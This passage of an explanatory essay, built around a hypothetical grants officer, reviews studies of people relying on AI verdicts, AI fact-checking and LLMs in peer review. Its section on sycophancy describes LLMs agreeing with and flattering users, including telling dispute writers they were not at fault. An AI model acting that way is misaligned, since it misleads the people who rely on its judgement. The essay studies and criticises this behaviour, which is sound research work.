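Naaman told Science News that he asks an AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. His research gives good reasons for this habit, although Williams-Ceci's experiments didn't test it. It is also encouraging that light users of AI in Abdulhai and colleagues' study wrote essays resembling those of people without AI, but they chose to use it lightly, so the resemblance may reflect the kind of people they were.

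If the officer writes the first draft herself, she works out her reasons before the AI can suggest any, and she can compare her own text with the edited one. If she starts from an AI draft of the letter about the reading programme, she has no earlier version to show her that the letter leaves out the comparison group. She would have to remember it after reading a fluent letter that gives a different reason.

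Starting from an AI draft can work when the person already knows the subject. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Across 62,811 sections of notes, clinicians deleted about 216,000 of the AI's sentences, rewrote 53,000 and added 166,000 of their own. They had been at the consultations, so they could tell what the AI had missed.

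The clinicians also added more hedges to the passages they rewrote (10,381) than they removed (6,990). But they made those passages longer, so the number of hedges per 1,000 words rose only slightly, from about 29 to about 30. The added hedges are therefore weak evidence that the AI had sounded too certain. The study had no group of clinicians who wrote their notes from scratch, so it can't show whether starting from a draft changed what they recorded.

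For most of her letters, the officer could compromise by listing her claims before asking the AI for a draft. For the reading programme she might write "not this round; promising; 20 pupils; no comparison group, main reason; unsure about larger schools; could reapply". That takes two or three minutes, or about an hour for 20 letters. The AI can turn the list into polite prose, and she can check the draft against the list. A second-language writer could make the list in his first language. For a difficult letter she should write the whole draft herself, because she may not discover her main reason just by making a list.

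None of this works for the rejected applications she hasn't read, because she has no reasons of her own to list. If the AI drafts an individual explanation for each refusal, she will be signing explanations that nobody at the foundation thought of. She could instead send a standard letter in which she truthfully states that the foundation used an AI to choose 20 of the 200 applications, though the applicants would learn less from it.

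## Asking an AI for a verdict

The officer can also skip the summary and ask the AI whether the reading programme deserves a grant, or whether the applicant is right that the method has worked abroad. This is the most direct form of delegated evaluation. She can compare a summary with its source and an edited letter with her draft, but a verdict may be a single word. To check it, she has to do the work she hoped to avoid and find the answer some other way.

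How people use such verdicts is hard to study in an office, because often nobody knows the right answer. So psychologists use questions with known answers and decide in advance when the AI will be wrong.

### An AI that is secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Each person answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

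In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

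The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. On the puzzles where it was wrong, people used it 52.8% of the time and followed it in 79.8% of those cases, so they took a wrong answer from it on about 42% of these puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). But their accuracy on these puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. In about two-thirds of the cases where people followed the bad advice, then, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. This is unsurprising, since the chatbot was offering the mistake people usually make.

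Shaw and Nave count every case of following a chatbot's wrong answer as cognitive surrender. People did this in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong. The measure doesn't distinguish someone who copied the answer without thinking from someone who read the explanation, thought about it and was fooled. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how they reason when they do.

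Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. Some of this increase was justified, because people using the chatbot, which was right about half the time, averaged about 51% correct instead of 46%. But confidence rose by about 12 points and accuracy by about 5. People who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

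### The break-even point

If *p* is the share of questions on which the AI is right, people with access to it can expect to get

*p* · 71.0% + (1 − *p*) · 31.5%

of the puzzles right. This exceeds the 45.8% they would get alone when *p* is greater than (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%. (The rounded gain and loss in the paper's abstract, 25 and 15 points, give 37.5%.) An AI could be wrong on most of these puzzles and people would still do better with it than without it.

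That figure is low because people didn't follow the chatbot blindly. Someone who always followed it would score *p*, so she would need it to be right more than 45.8% of the time. The participants ignored it on nearly half of the puzzles and overruled some of its mistakes, which protected them from a bad AI but limited their gain from a good one. If the AI were right 90% of the time, they would score 67% by this formula, while someone who always followed the AI would score 90%.

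This supports the reply that relying on an AI need not be irrational. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. But the average hides a loss on the questions the AI gets wrong. People get 31.5% of these right instead of 45.8%, whether the AI is wrong once in a hundred questions or every other time. Someone who always follows the AI gets none of them right. As an AI improves and people trust it more, they get more questions right on average, but each remaining mistake does more damage.

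The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the officer's work would break most of them:

- People follow the AI equally often whatever its record. In the experiment it was right about half the time. People who knew it was right 90% of the time would probably use it more.
- The AI's mistakes fall on questions of average difficulty, as they did here because the researchers placed them at random. A real AI may fail where the officer would have failed too, which costs her little, or where she knows something it doesn't, such as that a pilot project has closed.
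- All mistakes cost the same. If those the AI causes were three times as costly as those it prevents, the break-even point would be 63%.
- Nothing matters except the number of right answers. The formula leaves out the time she saves and anything she would have learned by doing the work.

So she can't use 36% as a standard for ranking software. The number also depends on how well people do alone, which Shaw and Nave's other two experiments changed.

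### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which measured their accuracy without it. The time limit cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. For these regular users to break even, the chatbot had to be right about 44% of the time without a time limit and 35% with one. The comparison is rough, since they chose to be regular users, but it makes sense that a hurried person, such as an officer with three weeks for 200 applications, has less to lose by asking an AI.

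The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

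| Group | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Rewards and feedback helped people at least as much without AI as with it. So when people had both, a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them. They got 63.3% right with it and 64.2% without it. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for, although the feedback repeatedly showed that they had made mistakes.

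Shaw and Nave gave the rewards and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of them worked. The officer's foundation might pay her a bonus for good decisions, but nobody will tell her immediately after each recommendation whether it was correct.

This experiment also measured people's confidence on each puzzle, and they were as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. A confidence rating 10 points higher did go with 22% better odds of being correct, but an officer who rereads only the verdicts that make her uneasy will still miss many of the bad ones.

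### The disappearance of "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but the officer can often decline to give one. If she can't judge the protein chemistry proposal, she can say so and pay a chemist to read it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI offers them an answer.

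In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the car a character drives. They could always decline to answer. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time because such details rarely appear in online text.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, as it might in a search engine. When no rewards were offered, people who saw the answer declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who didn't.

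Those extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the last three experiments, people who had no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore also have displaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given. One experiment measured their confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. On those terms an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third of these experiments to use the AI's prerecorded answers, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, the results were as follows:

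| With money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | Loss of about 3 cents |
| AI available | 8% | 16% | 76% | Loss of about 36 cents |

Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The stakes helped a little. Without them, people with the AI declined only 2% of the questions, got 11% right and consulted it an average of 5.27 times out of six, compared with 4.53 when money was at stake. Money made people slightly more willing to decline whether or not they had the AI, but the AI made them far less willing, even with money at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money, but they found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

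The incentive seems to have worked less well here than in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, probably for two reasons. These participants got no feedback, so they never found out how bad the AI was. They also couldn't work out the colour of a turtle they had forgotten, whereas someone who doubts an answer to the bat-and-ball problem can do the sum.

### What follows from choosing questions the AI gets wrong

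Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. If it had usually been right, people would have had a good reason to stop saying "I don't know", and nobody could have told sensible delegation from careless deference. Because the AI was so unreliable, they argue, sensible delegation can't explain why people said "I don't know" less often.

This argument goes too far, because whether relying on something is sensible depends on what a person could know at the time. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail. Many had probably seen chatbots answer questions about films correctly, and nothing in the experiment warned them that these questions were different. A tourist who follows a usually reliable guidebook to a restaurant that closed last week has made a reasonable decision with a bad result.

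The choice of questions also means that the fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% measures the damage when the AI is wrong, not the effect of access to AI on ordinary questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right, so participants using those models would have done better. Nobody has yet tested how often people say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. They might say it just as rarely, but that would usually do them no harm.

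The paper suggests that AI may change the point at which people decide they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation, consistent with the confidence ratings, is that people with the AI kept the same standard and wrongly thought they had met it. With money at stake, they rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, and anyone who really believes she has a 73% chance of being right should answer. People without the AI were, if anything, too willing to answer, since they rated their confidence at 37.7 but declined only 21% of the questions.

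If this explanation is right, telling the officer to be more willing to admit ignorance won't help much, because she won't feel ignorant with the AI's verdict in front of her. Before asking the AI, she would do better to decide whether she could judge the protein chemistry proposal herself. If she couldn't, reading the AI's answer doesn't change that, and she should still pay the chemist.

### Asking whether the news is true

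On the social network X, people tag the chatbot Grok under a post to find out whether to believe it. *Fact-check?* (2026) analyses these exchanges and describes the request as almost always a bare "is this true?" Professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume of claims online, so an AI that answered such requests well would be very useful.

An early experiment was discouraging. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or could choose to see them, and some saw fact checks by humans. The AI's verdicts were:

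| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured how much more often people believed true headlines than false ones. Human fact checks widened this gap by 18 percentage points. The AI's fact checks narrowed it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, but that change was small enough to be chance. Belief in true headlines fell by nearly 13 points when the AI called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them.

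The human fact checks worked mainly by making people believe more of the true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of those, so it had little chance of doing the same. But people could have learned more from its verdicts than they did. Someone who disbelieved every headline it called false and believed all the rest would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. Even an "unsure" verdict suggested that a headline was true, because 13 of the 15 headlines that got it were. Readers who became more willing to believe "unsure" headlines were therefore following a sound rule for this set, though they could have known that only by learning how this particular AI tends to answer.

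ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its error rates matter less now than how people responded to its verdicts. Later work makes it less likely that people discounted those verdicts because they knew an AI had written them. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew an AI had been involved.

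An AI label may even make fact-checks more credible to readers who suspect human fact-checkers of taking sides. According to an article from the University of Florida, people were more likely to call a fact-check objective, balanced and trustworthy when an AI had done it, and their political loyalties affected their reactions less. In a two-country study reported by University of Colorado Boulder (2026), AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. A reputation for objectivity would make an AI's wrong verdicts more convincing as well as its right ones.

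In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at where this reputation comes from. They showed 291 American adults social media posts that either an AI or a human had supposedly flagged as false. The flag came with contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording or no explanation. People trusted the AI and human fact-checkers equally, and Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* explains that two stereotypes about machines cancelled each other out. People thought machines were precise and impartial, which raised their trust in the AI, but lacked human judgement, which lowered it.

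The study had about 145 people judging each source, so it could easily have missed a small difference in trust. It also found that people understood a verdict better when it cited evidence than when it pointed to suspicious wording, but citing evidence was more likely to remind them that a machine lacks human judgement. They seem to expect an AI to be good at spotting odd phrases and bad at weighing sources.

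The study measured trust, while DeVerna and colleagues measured whether people ended up with accurate beliefs. A fact-checker can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Evidence helps with both if people check it, because a reader who gets a named source along with the verdict "false" can read the source instead of depending on the verdict.

### Verdicts that echo the person asking

A chatbot's verdict often depends on what the user hopes to hear. This tendency to agree with users or flatter them is called *sycophancy*. It is hardest to detect when someone asks who is in the right, because there is no answer to look up and the AI has only one side's account.

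In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven LLMs on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The top-voted comment on every post said they had. On average, the LLMs told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Top comments can be wrong, but a disagreement that large, always in the writer's favour, is hard to attribute to honest differences of opinion.

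The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Only one version took their side. Afterwards, people who had talked to that version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their version more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

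The researchers in this experiment told one version of the AI to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Nobody talked to a neutral AI, so the one-point difference is between people whom the AI had pushed in opposite directions. Some of it may come from the critical version making people feel guilt they didn't deserve, since the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and couldn't know who was to blame.

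Some people who had talked to the agreeable version called it "objective" and "fair", or praised its advice as free from bias. Users of the critical version used such words about equally often. People's impression that the AI was objective was therefore no guide to whether it had judged their case or repeated their own view of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people, and its main conclusions are the same.

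Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the missing comparison, an AI with no special instructions. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy above agreement, one told to be mildly agreeable, and one told to be strongly agreeable. On contested questions, the default agreed with whatever opinion the user stated 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the default's accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

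Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. But the strongly agreeable version was no more popular than the default, and people changed their opinions roughly as often with each version. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate effects. Still, it counts against the idea that an agreeable AI will sway people on any subject. People may well need more encouragement to excuse their own conduct than to keep their opinion on a policy.

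Counting changes of opinion would also miss the most likely harm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) explains that someone who takes an AI's supportive arguments at face value may keep the opinion she already had and hold it more firmly. In Naveed and Fain's study, the one clear effect on confidence was that people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less sure of their views.

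For the officer, sycophancy makes the AI's agreement less informative. In the earlier example, where she was right about 70% of applications and the AI about 90%, the verdicts they agreed on were right 95% of the time. Suppose she states her opinion first, and the AI agrees with her in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. They then agree on 83 applications in 100, but only 80% of those verdicts are right. The number of disagreements, which are her cue to look again, falls from 34 to 17.

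She can avoid most of this by asking first and telling the AI nothing about her own view. The wording of her question can still reveal it, since "Isn't this pilot too small?" invites a yes. She can test how much her view affects the verdict by asking about the same application in two separate conversations, saying in one that she is inclined to fund it and in the other that she is inclined to refuse. Naveed and Fain tested their versions in a similar way, by describing the same personal conflict from each side and counting how often the AI told both people that they were in the right. If the AI agrees with the officer both times, she should disregard both verdicts and read the application.

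## Having an AI judge on behalf of an institution

When the officer asks an AI for a verdict, the AI might mislead her, but the foundation makes the decision and the applicant bears the consequences. The foundation may have several officers who each use AI differently, and it owes applicants roughly the same treatment whichever officer reviews their application. So it needs to set a rule about what staff may hand to an AI and find out whether that rule changes who gets the money.

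The best evidence comes from scientific peer review. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the biggest (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) each receive more than 10,000 papers a year. Volunteer reviewers score each paper and comment on it. A more senior volunteer, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Most papers get three or four reviews, so researchers can compare reviews written with AI to reviews of the same paper written without it.

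### The line ICML drew

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. In 2026, with nearly four times as many submissions as in 2023, it introduced two policies. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique". Reviewers could not ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, points to raise, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review.

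ICML also forbids reviewers from asking an LLM for a summary of the paper. That makes sense if, as with the reading programme, a summary already contains judgements about what matters. In the workflow ICML recommended, the reviewer reads the paper and asks the LLM about unfamiliar concepts. The reviewer then writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement and three main reasons for it, all without the LLM. The LLM polishes the text only after that.

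The line is blurred in places. A reviewer who asks an LLM to explain why one step of a proof follows from the last may learn that it doesn't, and so get a criticism from a permitted question. Reviewers could also ask for overlaps with earlier papers, and finding these is a large part of judging originality. The policy did not mention checking whether the mathematics was correct, but in a survey afterwards, 40.7% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM for that.

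### The ICML experiment

ICML assigned some of these policies at random, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The two policies applied to 23,918 papers in the main track, and authors insisted on the conservative policy for 7,041 of them. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of the other 16,877 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Comparing these two groups is fair because their authors had all accepted the permissive policy, whereas authors who insist on a ban may write different kinds of papers.

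| | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The policies made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. The half-point gap in acceptance could easily be chance, since its 95% range runs from about 1.7 points in favour of the permissive policy to 2.7 points in favour of the conservative one. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not a one-point effect, which would be about 240 papers at a conference of this size.

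Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs also rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved the difference. Longer reviews may simply look better. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either one. 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, and the average difference in score between the groups was 0.002 points. Reviews written under the permissive policy were again longer, by 199 characters, but this time area chairs rated them no better.

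### Why this tested rules and not delegation

Both policies prohibited reviewers from delegating their judgement, so the experiment can't show what happens when an institution allows it. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In the survey, which 1,486 reviewers and chairs completed, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy (165 of 732) admitted using an LLM despite the ban. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% (155 of 425) admitted at least one forbidden use. About a quarter had brainstormed comments or questions with an LLM, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Another 8.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy used no LLM. Papers under that policy also often had some reviewers working under the conservative one.

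The near-zero difference in scores could hide a larger effect on some reviews, because the policies may have changed how only a minority were written. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 48.2% of reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% for the permissive policy. If Pangram was right, the choice of policy changed how people wrote about 13 in every 100 reviews. The 95% range for the difference in scores extends to 0.07 points, so those 13 reviews could each have been about half a point more generous (0.07/0.13) on a six-point scale without the experiment detecting it.

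The survey suggests a much bigger difference in behaviour, since 91.5% of permissive reviewers used an LLM and only 22.5% of conservative ones did. If those figures are right, the hidden effect could be at most about 0.1 points per review. But among all reviewers who used an LLM, the most common use was polishing their own text, which few people would expect to change a score. The estimate averages these reviews with the much smaller number in which an LLM supplied the criticism, so it is weak evidence of how LLM-supplied criticism affects scores.

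The true rates of rule-breaking may be higher than the survey suggests, because people volunteered for it and the organisers excluded those they had already caught. Reviewers who had won an award for good reviewing were overrepresented, although adjusting for this barely changed the figures. Those who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. One said that the LLM had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgement, which the policy was supposed to prevent.

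Of the reviewers who had used an LLM and answered questions about it, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. If these gains were real and large, the permissive groups, where far more reviewers used LLMs, should have shown clearly better reviews and higher confidence. The experiment found neither, so the reviewers probably overestimated how much the LLM had helped.

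### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR

An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), analyses all 7,404 papers and 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. According to a summary of its results by Zhu, Xiong and colleagues in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, and these gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers.

To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers paired papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one had received an AI-assisted review. The paper with the AI-assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

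However, these reviewers chose to use AI, so the difference may come from the kind of reviewer who makes that choice. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, notes that AI-assisted reviews tend to come from less confident reviewers and arrive close to the deadline. An unsure, hurried reviewer might give a weak paper a safe, middling score even without AI.

The ICML results support this explanation. For papers that the organisers had moved to the conservative policy, about 59% of reviews were written without AI, according to Pangram, compared with 37% for papers under the permissive policy. Papers had an average of 3.8 reviews, so those under the permissive policy each got about 0.8 more reviews with some AI in them. If each of these extra reviews had raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, the acceptance rate under the permissive policy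 should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was half a point lower, and the upper end of the 95% range is only 1.7 points higher. The comparison is rough, because a detector can classify a review as AI-written when an LLM has only polished it, and the two studies identified AI use differently.

A third study gave the AI a less direct role in the verdict. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI commented on over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, mainly to make them less vague. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs saw its comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. Zhu and colleagues report that 27% of reviewers revised their reviews, which became about 80 words longer and which evaluators judged more informative. The evaluators were blinded, but they could still have favoured longer reviews.

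The grants officer could use an AI in the same way. She would write her own assessment of an application, then ask the AI which of her criticisms are vague or don't refer to the text.

### When an AI writes the whole review

Neither ICML policy permitted full delegation, so researchers have studied it by having LLMs review papers that human reviewers had already scored. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR 2025. It gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7 out of 10, whether human reviewers had rated them good or bad.

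For a foundation with a fixed budget, bunched scores are worse than inflated ones. If an AI added two points to every application's score, the officer could still fund the top few. But if nearly every application gets a 6 or a 7, chance or something trivial will decide which ones rank highest.

Some models score more generously than human reviewers, and others more strictly. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs on 898 papers. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. A foundation that switches models between its spring and autumn rounds may therefore change its standard without anyone deciding to, and applicants who narrowly failed in one round would have succeeded in the other. It can still compare applications within a round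 if the same version of the same model scores them all.

Human reviewers also criticised unclear writing more often, while reviews from several LLMs more often criticised papers for lacking the details needed to repeat the work. Neither emphasis is obviously wrong, but a foundation that replaces its reviewers with an LLM changes which qualities it rewards.

The role an LLM is given can matter as much as which model is used. GPT-4o was lenient as a reviewer but harsh when Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide as an area chair would. It accepted 44 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. The conference had accepted all 44 of those papers, but also 63 of the 186 that GPT-4o rejected, so only the model's acceptances were a good guide to the conference's decisions. A foundation that used it to pick clear winners and had people judge the rest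 would do much better than one that followed all its decisions.

Actual area chairs did not seem to follow LLMs in this way. About 49% of their written recommendations at ICLR 2025 showed signs of substantial AI use. Given the same reviewer scores, those recommendations were somewhat more likely to favour acceptance than the others, the opposite of what GPT-4o's harshness would predict. This suggests that most area chairs used an LLM to write their recommendations but made the decisions themselves, although they may have used other models or asked different questions.

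Human reviewing is not a very high standard. Zhu and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, and one would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers planted an error in a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it, while GPT-4 could find some such errors.

Finding errors may be a better job for an AI than giving scores, because a person can check an alleged error. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 papers to see whether AI review systems would notice them. The systems noticed contradictions of a paper's main claims more often than contradictions of minor details, as they should. On a separate set of papers, scores inferred from the reviews of the researchers' own system correlated with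 human scores at 0.43 to 0.59 across three conferences, while another system's correlations ranged from almost zero to 0.20. An institution buying a review system therefore needs results for that system, not just for the model inside it.

### The order-swap test

An LLM judge can also prefer an application for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as where it comes in the list, how long it is or how closely it resembles the LLM's own style. The AI shopping agents that favoured the top row of a web page had a position bias. An institution can test for position bias without knowing which applications are better.

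Suppose the foundation has an AI pick the better application in each of 100 pairs. An officer then reruns the comparisons with the order within each pair swapped. The AI picks the same application both times in 82 pairs and a different one in the other 18. If the AI always gives the same answer when it sees the same pair in the same order, at least those 18 verdicts depended on the order.

The officer should check that assumption by rerunning some pairs in the same order, because many LLMs' answers vary at random. If the verdicts change about as often as they did when the order was swapped, the cause is randomness rather than order. Either way, the foundation should not base a refusal on a verdict that changed.

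The 18 changed verdicts can also show whether the AI favours one position or is guessing. In each of these pairs, it picked either the application listed first both times or the one listed second both times. If it picked the first in 14 or more of the 18 pairs, it probably favours whatever comes first. An even split would look more like guessing. In that case, the AI probably guessed on about 36 pairs, because two guesses agree half the time, and the 18 pairs where its guesses agreed would look like firm verdicts.

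If one application in each pair is really better, the AI must have been wrong once in each of the 18 pairs where its verdict changed between the two runs. That is an average of at least 9 errors per run across 100 pairs, so its average accuracy can't be higher than 91%. It could be much lower, because the other 82 verdicts could also be wrong. An AI that always picked the longer application would pass this test by giving the same verdict both times, even if the shorter one was better.

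With 100 pairs, the true rate of changed verdicts could be between about 12% and 27%. This estimate is precise enough to show that the AI's verdict on a close pair needs checking. The officer can run every comparison in both orders, accept the consistent results provisionally and judge the inconsistent ones herself. This doubles the cost of using the AI, but the AI usually costs little compared with her time.

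She can test for length bias in a similar way. She takes ten applications, adds a page to each that repeats what is already there, and has the AI score both versions. If the longer versions score higher, the AI rewards padding. People also reward padding, as the padded reviews showed, so a human second opinion may not correct the bias unless the person knows to look for it.

### Does AI favour AI-written text?

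An AI judge might also favour text that resembles its own. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLMs rated their own text above other text, and in which LLM assistants choosing between two options consistently preferred the one an LLM had presented. If that holds for grant applications, an applicant could gain an advantage just by having an AI rewrite his proposal.

Researchers analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML to see whether AI-assisted peer reviews favour AI-assisted papers. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored papers written without AI 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looked at first like favouritism.

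Comparing reviews of the same paper removed most of the difference. Among papers with both kinds of review, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were higher by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and by 0.24 points for the others. The remaining difference of 0.10 points could be due to chance.

Leniency towards weak papers could also explain the apparent preference for AI-written text. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored better papers almost the same. When the researchers sorted these papers into four bands by quality, about 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell into the lowest band, compared with 28% of the others. Leniency alone would therefore produce a difference of about 0.11 points (0.45 × 0.24), close to what they found.

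Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favouritism is really leniency towards weak papers. They are probably mostly right, but their data can't rule out a modest preference for AI-assisted papers. The comparison within bands included only 333 AI-assisted papers, 29 of them in the top band. In that band, AI-assisted reviews were 0.37 points more generous to AI-assisted papers than to others. That is a large difference, but chance could easily produce it with so few papers.

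A person also had the final say on the score in all of these reviews. The earlier studies measured LLMs judging on their own, which is closer to what happens when a foundation has an AI rank applications. When GPT-4o wrote whole reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, it scored AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.6 points higher. The difference between the two groups disappeared among accepted papers at all three conferences, so it too may reflect leniency towards weak work. But human reviewers already liked the accepted papers, and a preference for AI-written text might matter most in papers they did not like.

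The officer can test her own system more directly. She has an AI rewrite ten applications without changing any facts, checks that the rewrites keep every claim and hedge, and has the ranking AI score both versions. Both versions describe the same project, so any consistent gain in score comes from the wording. If the wording counts for a lot, applicants who use AI will push out those who don't. She could reduce the effect by scoring a plain list of each project's aims, methods, costs and evidence instead of the prose, although someone would have to check those lists too.

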